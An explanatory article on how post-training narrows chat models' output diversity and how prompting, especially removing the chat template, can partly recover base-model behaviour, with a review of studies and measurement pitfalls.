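# Recovering Base-Model Skills from Chat Models through Prompting

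## What a base model can do that its chat version may not

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A model with only this training is a base model. Developers then give most models further training, known as post-training, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The result is a chat model, which papers also call an "instruction-tuned" or "aligned" model. Post-training makes the model much more useful to most people, but it also appears to weaken some of the base model's skills, such as writing varied text or choosing at random. Many developers release only the chat model, so researchers and hobbyists have tried to recover these skills by changing only the prompt. A recovery prompt is any prompt written for that purpose.

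### From continuing text to answering requests

A base model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token according to them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Nothing in this loop marks a question as something to answer. If questions of a certain kind mostly appeared in lists of questions in the training text, another question is a good prediction of what comes next.

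*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the chat model InstructGPT, includes several examples of a base model continuing a prompt instead of following it. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, the base model underneath InstructGPT, returned three more story requests. InstructGPT wrote the story. Given a recipe and an instruction to turn it into a shopping list, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, the baking time. InstructGPT wrote the list, but only after producing the same baking step, so it still continued the recipe before following the instruction. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the contrast, so the examples show the kind of failure but not how common it was.

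A good prompt could make GPT-3 behave somewhat more like an assistant. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix of examples that put it in an instruction-following mode. Recovery prompts are meant to do the opposite, making a chat model behave more like a base model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or now often other models, write good answers to a set of requests. The model keeps the same next-token objective as before but trains on these pairs, so it learns to predict an answer after a request.

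Preference training comes next and uses a different signal. In the InstructGPT version, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learned to score answers the way the raters did. Reinforcement learning then pushed the chat model towards high scores $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the SFT model. If such training ran all the way to its optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ would be proportional to

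$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, if two answers were equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 higher, it would end up about 150 times as probable as the other. Real training stops short of the formula's optimum but moves toward it, turning small differences in score into large differences in probability, even between answers that most readers would call equally good. Raters' liking for familiar wording may add to the effect. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer without a reward model.

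Many current recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, lists the training stages in order: pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to long contexts, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. SFT datasets have also grown. InstructGPT's held about 13,000 prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that SFT for one Olmo 3 variant used about 2.3 million reasoning traces.

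### One request, with and without a chat template

A chat model still continues text. This is the central point of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for language models. One of its examples shows what happens to the request "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" before it reaches the model.

A completion prompt is plain text for the model to continue, and here it is only that sentence. A base model might add a second silly question, a forum reply, or the rest of a joke.

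A chat template wraps the same sentence in special tokens and role markers. For Zephyr, a chat model built on the base model Mistral-7B, the sequence starts with a system marker, an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, and an end token. A user marker, the helicopter question and another end token follow. The sequence ends with an assistant marker, and the model continues from there. In the guide's sample run, it produced a pirate's explanation that helicopters are not food. Hugging Face warns that without the final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Templates also differ between chat models built on the same base, and the wrong markers can make a model perform drastically worse.

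So the template is part of the prompt. Whoever can send raw text to the model can also alter or drop it.

### Temperature and mode collapse

A model's probabilities matter as much as its top answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and a base model and its chat version give the probabilities in the first two columns below (all the numbers here are invented).

| Next word | Base model | Chat model | Chat model, temperature 1.4 | Chat model, temperature 2 |
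|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 35% | 97% | 86% | 43% |
| blue | 30% | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |
| green | 20% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| yellow | 14.9% | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 unsuitable words together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 44% |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random using the probabilities in such a column. A hundred draws from the base model would give a good mix of colours, while a hundred from the chat model would give red about 97 times. The chat model's behaviour is an example of mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few outputs when many are valid. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France does not show mode collapse, because the question has only one valid answer.

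Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the column before the draw. At temperature $T$ each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so that $T = 1$ changes nothing and higher values even things out. It looks like the obvious cure, and the last two columns show why it disappoints. At temperature 2, red is still eight times as likely as blue, and 44 percent of the draws are now unsuitable words. Getting red and blue back to the base model's ratio would take a temperature of about 27, at which more than 99 percent of the draws would be junk.

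A real model behaved much like this. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a widely discussed forum post, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" and got nearly the same reply each time, roughly that there is no one answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text stayed close to the stock reply until the first nonsense word, which came early, and then became incoherent. Deleting the over-likely token by hand is not a general fix either, because sometimes a near-certain token is just the second half of a word.

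### The weakened skills, and where the worry began

Variety in writing is the most clearly measured loss. Karouzos and colleagues generated sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3 models and estimated that the base model's sixteen amounted to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished chat models. However, a judge model rated the chat models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of pairs.

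A chat model may give the same "random" number in most runs. It may also be worse at adapting to examples in a prompt, which matters when they point away from the usual answer, as with a made-up labelling scheme. A base model is originally trained to predict human text. Given half of a complaint letter, it spreads its probabilities over the ways such a writer might continue, including clumsy ones, whereas a chat model may lean towards what an assistant would write.

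Concern about how well chat models use examples goes back to InstructGPT. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's score after reinforcement learning fell from about 70 to 52 on SQuADv2 (a reading test), from 35 to 28 on DROP (reasoning with the numbers in a passage) and from 40 to 27 on French-to-English translation. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 70, 33 and 37.

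Those figures are dated and cover only one model family from 2022. The fix was a change to training, which doesn't help someone who has only a finished chat model. Later work has looked beyond test scores to the variety of models' outputs. Karouzos and colleagues were able to track this variety through each stage of Olmo 3's training because its checkpoints were released. Outsiders could not do this with GPT-3.

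The other starting point is janus's post, which made "mode collapse" a common term for the problem. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. Telling text-davinci-002 that the number came from a fair die did not remove the bias, as the model then favoured the highest face.

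The post blamed RLHF, but janus later corrected this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes. A reply post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97 and no consistent ordering of the models across four prompts. One commenter pointed out that the proper base model for comparison was code-davinci-002, not davinci. Another objected to measuring spread one token at a time, since a set of stories can vary in every sentence and still all end at the same wedding party. The observation of collapse has held up better than the RLHF explanation, and in one line of Olmo 3 models most of the loss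 of diversity came at the SFT stage.

### What a working prompt proves, and a failed one does not

The same post contains an early example of a prompt that recovers base-model behavior. When janus presented the task as a Python interpreter session with code that prints a random integer, text-davinci-002 spread its answers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci did on that prompt. The effect was much weaker when the same code appeared inside a chat-style dialogue.

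When a chat model seems to have lost some of a skill, the skill may still be in the model but not be elicited by the usual prompt. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Or post-training may have changed the model's probabilities so much that no prompt tested so far recovers the old behaviour. In the worst case janus described, training would have scrambled the reasonable continuations together with the unreasonable ones. After looking at the most likely tokens, janus thought this usually hadn't happened, because most were still sensible words, though with probabilities close to zero.

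If a prompt brings back the base model's behaviour, that is strong evidence that the chat model still has the skill, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). But the prompt must not supply the skill itself, for instance by listing the colours it then asks for. The outputs must also resemble the base model's and not just be more varied, since sampling at temperature 2 also makes outputs more varied.

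A failed prompt is only weak evidence that a chat model has lost a skill, because there are endlessly many other prompts to try. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill has a 50 percent chance of having survived, and that a sensible prompt brings out a surviving skill one time in five. A clear success would almost settle the question, but a failure would only lower the chance of survival to 44 percent. Ten failures would lower it to about 10 percent if the prompts were really different attempts, but ten rewordings of one idea count for hardly more than one attempt.

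There is also direct evidence that a model's answers can fail to reflect what it represents internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. On average, the answers were somewhat worse after post-training. The base model is not always better, though. When the task was to judge whether statements containing a "not" were true, several base models answered badly and post-training fixed this. Both tasks involve yes-or-no judgments, and being able to detect authorship from a model's activations does not show that a prompt could bring back varied prose.

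Karouzos and colleagues draw the much firmer conclusion that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which would rule out prompting. They started the reasoning models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered directly, and variety did not return beyond small gains on a couple of tasks. This is decent evidence that written-out reasoning does not cause the collapse, but it tests only one change to the prompt. A different change, removing the chat template, has worked on other models. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared five chat models on nine tasks with and without the template, and outputs were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 model-task pairs.

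## Comparing a chat model with the base model it came from

Yun and colleagues found that dropping the chat template usually makes a chat model's output more varied. Determining whether the output is then as varied as the base model's requires testing the base model too. That comparison is easy to get wrong, partly because the base model's score also depends on its prompt and settings.

### Setting up the comparison

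The base model has to be better at the task than the chat model, or there is nothing to recover. This is worth checking for each task, because similar tasks can give different results. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and chat models on predicting what people did in games. In games with many rounds, such as bargaining, the base model's predictions fitted the human decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The chat model's predictions were better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even within bargaining, the chat model usually predicted first-round decisions better (61 comparisons to 32), while the base model was usually better from the second round on (82 to 4).

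The chat model should also have been trained from the exact base model it is compared with. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in size or pretraining data can be mistaken for an effect of post-training. Janus's comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci had this weakness.

The base model needs a prompt that suits it. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with an unfinished data field labelled "decision" for the model to complete. When they tried looser endings, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. A chat model would have easily outperformed a base model prompted that way.

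When variety is being compared, a badly chosen base prompt is harder to notice because the output still looks fine. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models for metaphors. The prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87 of 100 samples, and Olmo 3 7B called it a thief in 85. Putting three well-known metaphors before the new one also made the answers converge. A researcher who used either of these altered prompts would conclude that the base model had little variety to begin with.

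Decoding settings, such as temperature, should be the same for both models, as should the number and length of samples. A larger set of samples can contain more distinct stories, and small sets are noisy. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) fixes length in bytes across training stages, because the amount of text in a token varies. An exception for one model may be reasonable, but it should be reported. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a study of prompts that make base models act like assistants, takes the most likely token from every model but penalizes repetition only in base models, to keep them from looping. In a study of variety, that penalty could cause some of the measured difference.

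Using the same decoding settings for both models can still favour one of them. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that the quality of a base model's answers depended heavily on these settings, and that with good ones the base model could follow instructions without any examples. It seems best to report results both with matched settings and with each model's own best settings.

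A study of recovery prompts should report how often they produce unusable outputs, since a prompt that works one time in five has not recovered much. Nonsense and off-topic replies make a set of outputs more varied, but leaving them out without saying so hides these failures. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a game if either model assigned valid answers less than 80 percent of its probability on average, which keeps broken prompts from determining the result.

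Researchers should choose the recovery prompt on one set of cases and score it on another. Suppose fifty prompts all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each is tested on its own 100 cases. The best of them will score about 61 percent by luck. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports that prompts chosen without extra held-out examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, on average, so earlier work that used such examples had overestimated its models. The set used to choose the prompt also needs to be large enough. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) points out that with too few cases, noise hides the differences between similar prompts. The base model should get a comparable search, because trying fifty prompts on the chat model and only one on the base model favors the chat model.

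### Four scores and the share of the gap closed

A full comparison tests both the base model and the chat model, each with the plain prompt it would normally get and with the recovery prompt. Many comparisons would leave out the base model with the recovery prompt. In the invented example below, the plain prompt is a completion prompt for the base model and a request inside the chat template for the chat model.

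| | Plain prompt | Recovery prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 80 |
| Chat model | 50 | 65 |

The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{\text{prompted chat score} - \text{plain chat score}}{\text{base score} - \text{plain chat score}}.$$

The recovery prompt closes 15 of the 20 points between the chat model and the base model's plain score of 70, or 75 percent. But the same prompt lifts the base model to 80, perhaps because it explains the task better, which would help almost any model. Measured against 80, the prompt closes 15 of 30 points, or 50 percent. When both models get the prompt, the base model still leads by 15 points, down from 20 without it, so most of the chat model's gain looks like a general improvement rather than the recovery of something post-training took away.

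A recovery prompt can also hurt the base model, for example by giving instructions that it doesn't follow. If the prompt lowered the base model's score from 70 to 40, the chat model's 65 would beat it without having recovered anything, and the right comparison would still be with 70. The formula should therefore use the higher of the base model's scores with and without the prompt. This also matters when measuring variety. In the metaphor experiment, the base model converged on rivers and thieves when prompted with "Sure! Happy to help.", so matching it under that prompt would not show that a chat model had recovered the base model's original variety.

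Shapira and colleagues ran both kinds of model with and without the chat template. Base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model had its usual format, by 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both had the template. Base models therefore still won most pairs without the template. The drop from 9.7 to 5.0 may mean that removing the template helped some chat models, or that different pairs passed the filters. Win counts don't measure how much of the gap closed in any one pair.

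Prompt format can change the size of the gap between a chat model and its base model without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ranking. The chat versions agreed better than their base models with either format, but the margins for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter chat models were much larger with the chat template. The share of the gap closed would therefore also depend on the prompt format.

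The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the base model scores 52 and the chat model 50, a prompted score of 51.5 again gives 75 percent, but a one-point error in any of the scores could change the share substantially. For variety, a share above 100 percent is no better than 100 percent, because the aim is to match the base model.

Closing a high share of the gap to the base model can be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues reported no real recovery of variety when they gave the Olmo 3 Think model an empty reasoning section, but their figures for summaries show a large rise. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the diversity score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, against 0.353 for the base model, which closes 84 percent of the gap. But the win rate, the percentage of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary, fell from 38 to 12.5 percent, well below the base model's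 26. Much of the new variety probably came from bad summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the same change closed 69 percent of the gap, and the win rate fell from 98 to 50 percent, close to the base model's 48. That looks more like a partial return to base-model behaviour, though similar averages don't prove that the summaries were alike.

### Where Olmo 3 models lose their variety

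The same study is the most detailed account so far of how much variety each training stage removes. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. All the models descend from one base model, by three routes:

- The Think models learn to write out their reasoning. Their SFT data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
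- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then went through the same two later stages.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning, so the results concern only final answers. Their main measure is the average distance between outputs, with each output represented as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They also measured variety in wording, contradictions between outputs, and the effective number of distinct outputs. The table gives the average change in the main measure at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

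| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The share retained is the final model's score divided by the base model's. It differs from the share of the gap closed, which is measured from the chat model's plain score, so it is zero before any recovery prompt is used.

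Temperature explains little of this. Lowering the base model's temperature from the developers' recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its score by 11 percent on average. The wording also did not become more uniform in every case. On stories, the final Think model scored higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80, up from 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20, down from 0.54).

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing to the training data. The Think models copied two teachers with a narrow range of answers and lost most of their variety at once. DPO had little left to remove, since the preferred and rejected answers were probably much alike by then. The Instruct models learned from more sources, entered DPO with more variety, and lost more of it there. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing only the data. The Instruct models' 38 percent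 also combines two rounds of SFT, with a steep fall in the Think round and a partial recovery in the next. Results also differed widely between tasks. On one code-reasoning test, the Instruct models lost 9 percent at SFT and 63 percent at DPO, while on a code-writing test they lost 73 percent at SFT and 4 percent at DPO.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that in two earlier OLMo models, DPO reduced diversity much more than SFT did, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had little effect. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from Olmo 3 and another open family, Tülu 3, were already very similar after SFT and became only modestly more so later. They left out the base models, which would have needed different prompts, so their result can't show how much diversity SFT removed. No single stage seems to be responsible in every recipe, which is a reason to compare with the original base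 model in a recovery experiment, not with a model that has only been through SFT. A Think model at that stage is already nearly as narrow as the finished one.

Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that SFT mostly brings out preferences the base model already has. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images they later tested. The model still settled on favourite images for most topics. Adding one example with the favourite image raised that image's frequency to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the image became common only after five to seven copies. If this holds more widely, part of the gap between chat and base models comes from always addressing the chat model as an assistant, and prompts that avoid this have a better chance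 of recovering base-model skills. The evidence is limited to metaphors on five topics and a small training set.

### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A model's outputs can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all outputs and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. Fewer mistakes cannot explain a drop in variety among the correct outputs.

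On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, 83 percent of the drop remained among correct outputs. The share was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a code-writing test. For MBPP, another code-writing test, the text of the paper gives 38 percent, but its table implies more for the finished models. The score fell from 0.291 for the base model to 0.069 for the Instruct model among all outputs, and from 0.196 to 0.058 among correct ones. The second drop is 62 percent of the first (0.138 out of 0.222), and the Think model's figure is about 65 percent. The method needs at least two correct outputs per problem, so a weak base model is scored on the problems that were easier for it.

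A recovery prompt that restored all of the base model's variety on HumanEval would therefore mostly restore errors. The variety can still help in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent. The Think model's accuracy, already 93 percent, rose only 0.4 points because its answers hardly differed.

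### When the base model is not available

All 120 pairs in the game study have open weights. For a closed chat model, the base model's scores are unavailable, so the comparison needs a substitute for them.

A chat model can be compared with an older or related base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002, the last available model of its family without reinforcement learning. This model can show how a base model writes, but not what a newer chat model lost, because the newer model had a different starting point. Some models that can continue plain text are not base models. The same study used GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, and that model had already been through RLHF. Newer open base models may have been trained on the output of chat models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, whose base version needed less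 prompting to converge.

Human data can show whether a prompt brings a chat model closer to what people say or do, but not whether the base model was ever that close. In the one-shot games, where chat models predicted people better than base models did, a prompt that restored base-model behaviour would make the predictions worse.

Another possible stand-in is how often each answer appears in a large body of text, since base models learn from such text. But a base model responds to the whole prompt rather than simply repeating overall frequencies. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text alone could not predict which answers a model would converge on. A closed model's training text is also usually secret, so the counts would have to come from other text.

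A stated target works for tasks with a known correct distribution, such as rolls of a fair die. Comparing the chat model with the target shows whether it does the task well, but a base model might miss the target too, as davinci did when it slightly favored 42. Researchers can still calculate how much of the gap to any of these substitutes a prompt closes, as long as they call it the gap to human data or to the stated target, not to the base model.

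## Running a chat model without its chat template

Software adds the chat template before the text reaches the model, so anyone who runs a chat model with open weights can leave it out. Common libraries have one function that turns a list of messages into a single string with role markers and another that turns a string into tokens, so it is enough to skip the first and give the second plain text. Programs that serve models on a local machine often have separate entry points for chat and text completion. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly accept only messages and add the template on their own servers, so the method doesn't work there.

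### What the model receives and where it stops

In one of Yun and colleagues' tasks, the whole input without the template is "Please write a news about a random topic." With the template, Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives the same sentence wrapped in its role markers. Qwen2.5's template also adds a system message identifying the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. Leaving out that template therefore removes both the markers and an instruction, and either omission could change the output.

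Without the template's markers, the model may continue the request instead of answering it. It is also less likely to stop, because chat models learn to end a reply with an end-of-turn marker, and they are less likely to predict one when no marker opened the turn. Many templates use one token for the end of a turn and another for the end of a document, so a script that checks for only one can run past the other.

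In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) measured how often such text degenerates into repetition. They ran sixteen models from four families without templates, using 36 short openings that name no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Each model continued until it ended the text or reached 4,096 tokens. They called an output degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetitions made up at least 5 percent of the text.

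By that definition, 6.8 percent of the 256,000 outputs were degenerate, and the rate ranged from 1.9 percent for the DeepSeek models to 10.3 percent for the Qwen models. In more than 96 percent of these cases, the repetition continued to the token limit. On average it began after about 3,000 characters in the DeepSeek outputs and more than 6,000 in the Qwen outputs. A limit of a few hundred tokens would probably avoid most of these loops, although the rates may differ for prompts that set a task.

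Some of the repeated passages were pieces of conversation. In one GPT-OSS output, "You're welcome!" and "Thank you!" alternated, each followed by an offer of more help and a wish for a fantastic day. One DeepSeek output contained a mathematics question attributed to a human and a solution attributed to "gpt". Stock phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS. A chat model has learned what conversations look like, and without a template to mark whose turn it is, it may write both sides.

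The usual remedies are a token limit and a list of stop phrases, such as "User:" at the start of a line. Both shorten the text, which can affect a diversity score.

### Five chat models on nine tasks

The study in which plain prompts gave more variety in 41 of 45 cases used five chat models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yun and colleagues gave them three kinds of task:

- Commonsense tasks ask for an answer to a question, or for a sentence that uses given concepts such as hay, eat and horse.
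- Story tasks supply an opening for the model to complete.
- Open-ended tasks ask for a news item, a travel destination or a book.

Each of the six commonsense and story tasks had 512 prompts, and each model wrote 10 responses to every prompt. For the open-ended tasks, each model wrote 1,024 responses. The temperature was 1.0 throughout.

For the commonsense and story tasks, the diversity score is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two responses, averaged over all pairs of responses to a prompt and then over prompts. It is 0 when all the responses to each prompt have the same embedding, and it is an imperfect measure of variety. For the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o reduced each response to a label, such as the title of the book. The score is the entropy of these labels, which is higher when responses are spread over more of them. The table gives scores with and without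 the template for one task of each kind.

| | CommonGen (sentences) | ROCStory (short stories) | Book titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

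The gain depends heavily on the task. Removing the template raised ROCStory scores by 42 to 122 percent. On CommonGen, where the prompt already determines most of the content, the change ranged from a 7 percent drop to a 30 percent rise.

The template gave more variety in four cases. The table shows two of them, Llama on CommonGen and Qwen on book titles. The other two are Tulu on travel destinations (3.87 against 3.73) and Qwen on news (0.120 against 0.109). All four differences are about 10 percent or less.

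The choice of model can matter as much as the template. On ROCStory, Tulu with its template scored higher than Llama, Qwen or Phi without theirs. This may be partly because the Tulu model had been through SFT but not preference training, though the models also differ in many other ways.

The scores for book titles don't fit the formula that the paper gives for them. It defines a normalized entropy,

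$$D = \frac{-\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)}{\log |\mathcal{E}|},$$

where $P(e)$ is the share of responses with label $e$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of different labels. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common, and it then equals $\log |\mathcal{E}|$, so the normalized score cannot exceed 1. A score of 4.03 is impossible. Most likely the table shows entropy without the division. If so, and if the logarithms are natural ones, Llama's book titles went from the variety of about 4 equally common titles to that of about 56.

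The division would matter because a model that splits its answers evenly between two titles would get the same perfect score as one that splits them evenly among fifty. The news scores are all below 0.22 and may be on yet another scale. It makes sense to compare scores only within a column, and only if the researchers used the same formula for the whole column.

### Which part of the template matters

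To find out what in the template reduces variety, Yun and colleagues compared four forms of the same prompt on three models and three tasks:

- The full template has the markers that the model saw in training.
- The fake template keeps the layout but replaces the markers with meaningless ones.
- The minimal dialog has no special markers, only the plain words "user:" before the request and "assistant:" after it.
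- The bare instruction is the request alone.

The bare instruction gave the most variety. The minimal dialog gave more variety than the full and fake templates but remained well below the bare instruction. The special tokens can't be the whole cause, since two ordinary words that suggest a conversation bring back much of the narrowing. This agrees with janus's observation that code for a random number worked much less well inside a chat-style dialogue. Removing the special tokens but leaving the role names is therefore a poor test of a chat model's variety.

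Over the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions, the models' next-token probabilities were also more concentrated with the template than without it. Raising the temperature increased variety in both cases, but less with the template.

Asking for variety inside the template usually helped less than removing the template. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a request to be creative raised the ROCStory score from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template raised it to 0.38. On travel destinations, the request did better than removing the template (3.51 against 3.13). On book titles, it lowered the score from 2.15 to 0.95.

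In another experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the 3-billion-parameter base model Llama-3.2-3B on instructions, one with a chat template and one without. They tested the first version with and without the template, and the second only without it.

| Diversity score | Trained with template, tested with it | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
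| WritingPrompts | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ROCStory | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Story Cloze | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Travel destinations | 4.21 | 3.54 | 4.71 |
| Book titles | 4.41 | 3.66 | 3.93 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that a model trained without a template gives about as varied output as one trained with a template and tested without it. The WritingPrompts results support this, but on ROCStory and Story Cloze, training without a template produced only 31 and 18 percent of the gain in variety that came from removing it at test time. On those two tasks, the larger effect may come from taking the model out of the format in which it learned to answer, rather than from plain text itself. If so, a chat model trained on many formats, including plain text, would gain less from having its template removed.

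The model trained with a template also gave more varied travel destinations and book titles with the template than without it, while most of the released models were more varied without it. The advantage of plain prompts is most consistent for stories and answers to questions.

None of these diversity tests includes a base model, so they show that variety increases but not that it reaches a base model's level. The results also don't include the number of outputs that failed to do the task.

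### How much of the gap is left

*Mind the Gap* compares three conditions on one task, writing stories: the base model with a completion prompt, the chat model with the same completion prompt, and the chat model with its chat template. It does this for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two OLMo models.

The study took 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum where people post them for others to write up. Each idea had 50 stories written by people. The completion prompt gave the idea, "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of one of the human stories. Without those tokens, the base models often repeated themselves or wrote something other than a story. The chat version replaced "The story is as follows:" with "Write a story", kept the 20 tokens and applied the chat template. Each model wrote 50 stories per idea, one for each human opening, at a temperature of 1.0.

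One of the measures, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different stories in a set. It is 1 if all 50 stories are the same and 50 if they have nothing in common. The study calculated it from embeddings and from the stories' words and short phrases, and used a separate entropy measure on the embeddings.

On each of these measures, the base models wrote more varied stories than the chat models, whether or not the chat models used the template (p < 0.001 in every comparison). The chat models wrote more varied stories from the completion prompt than with the template (p < 0.01), except for Llama 3.1 8B on the Vendi score for wording. Dropping the template therefore recovered some of the lost variety but left a gap on all five models. The share of the gap it closed is hard to state because the paper charts the scores without giving exact values.

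The 50 different openings add some variety to every condition, so the chat models' stories might have looked less varied if the models had received one identical prompt 50 times. Some of the recovery may also come from a difference between the prompts other than the markers, since the chat prompt asked for a story while the completion prompt presented one already under way.

*Mind the Gap* also used MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. The chat models scored better with the completion prompt than with the template, so the added variety didn't simply come at the expense of quality. The base models scored high, but the paper acknowledges that they may have seen the same stories in pretraining, which would raise their scores.

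Yun and colleagues got a different result when they measured how well a model answered requests. Their trained model wrote 32 answers to each of 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and a reward model picked the best. Answers written with the template won more often than answers written without it, however many candidates the reward model could choose from. The template helps the model write answers that a reward model scores highly, which is a different aim from writing stories that resemble human ones.

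In a small test of templates, Kwon and Zou also had fourteen models each write 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time." With templates, most responses described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, the images included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Kwon and Zou plot all fourteen models' responses together, so some of the variety could come from different models each repeating a different image. The test included no base model, and Fortier and colleagues, who did find varied metaphors about time in base models, used a differently worded prompt.

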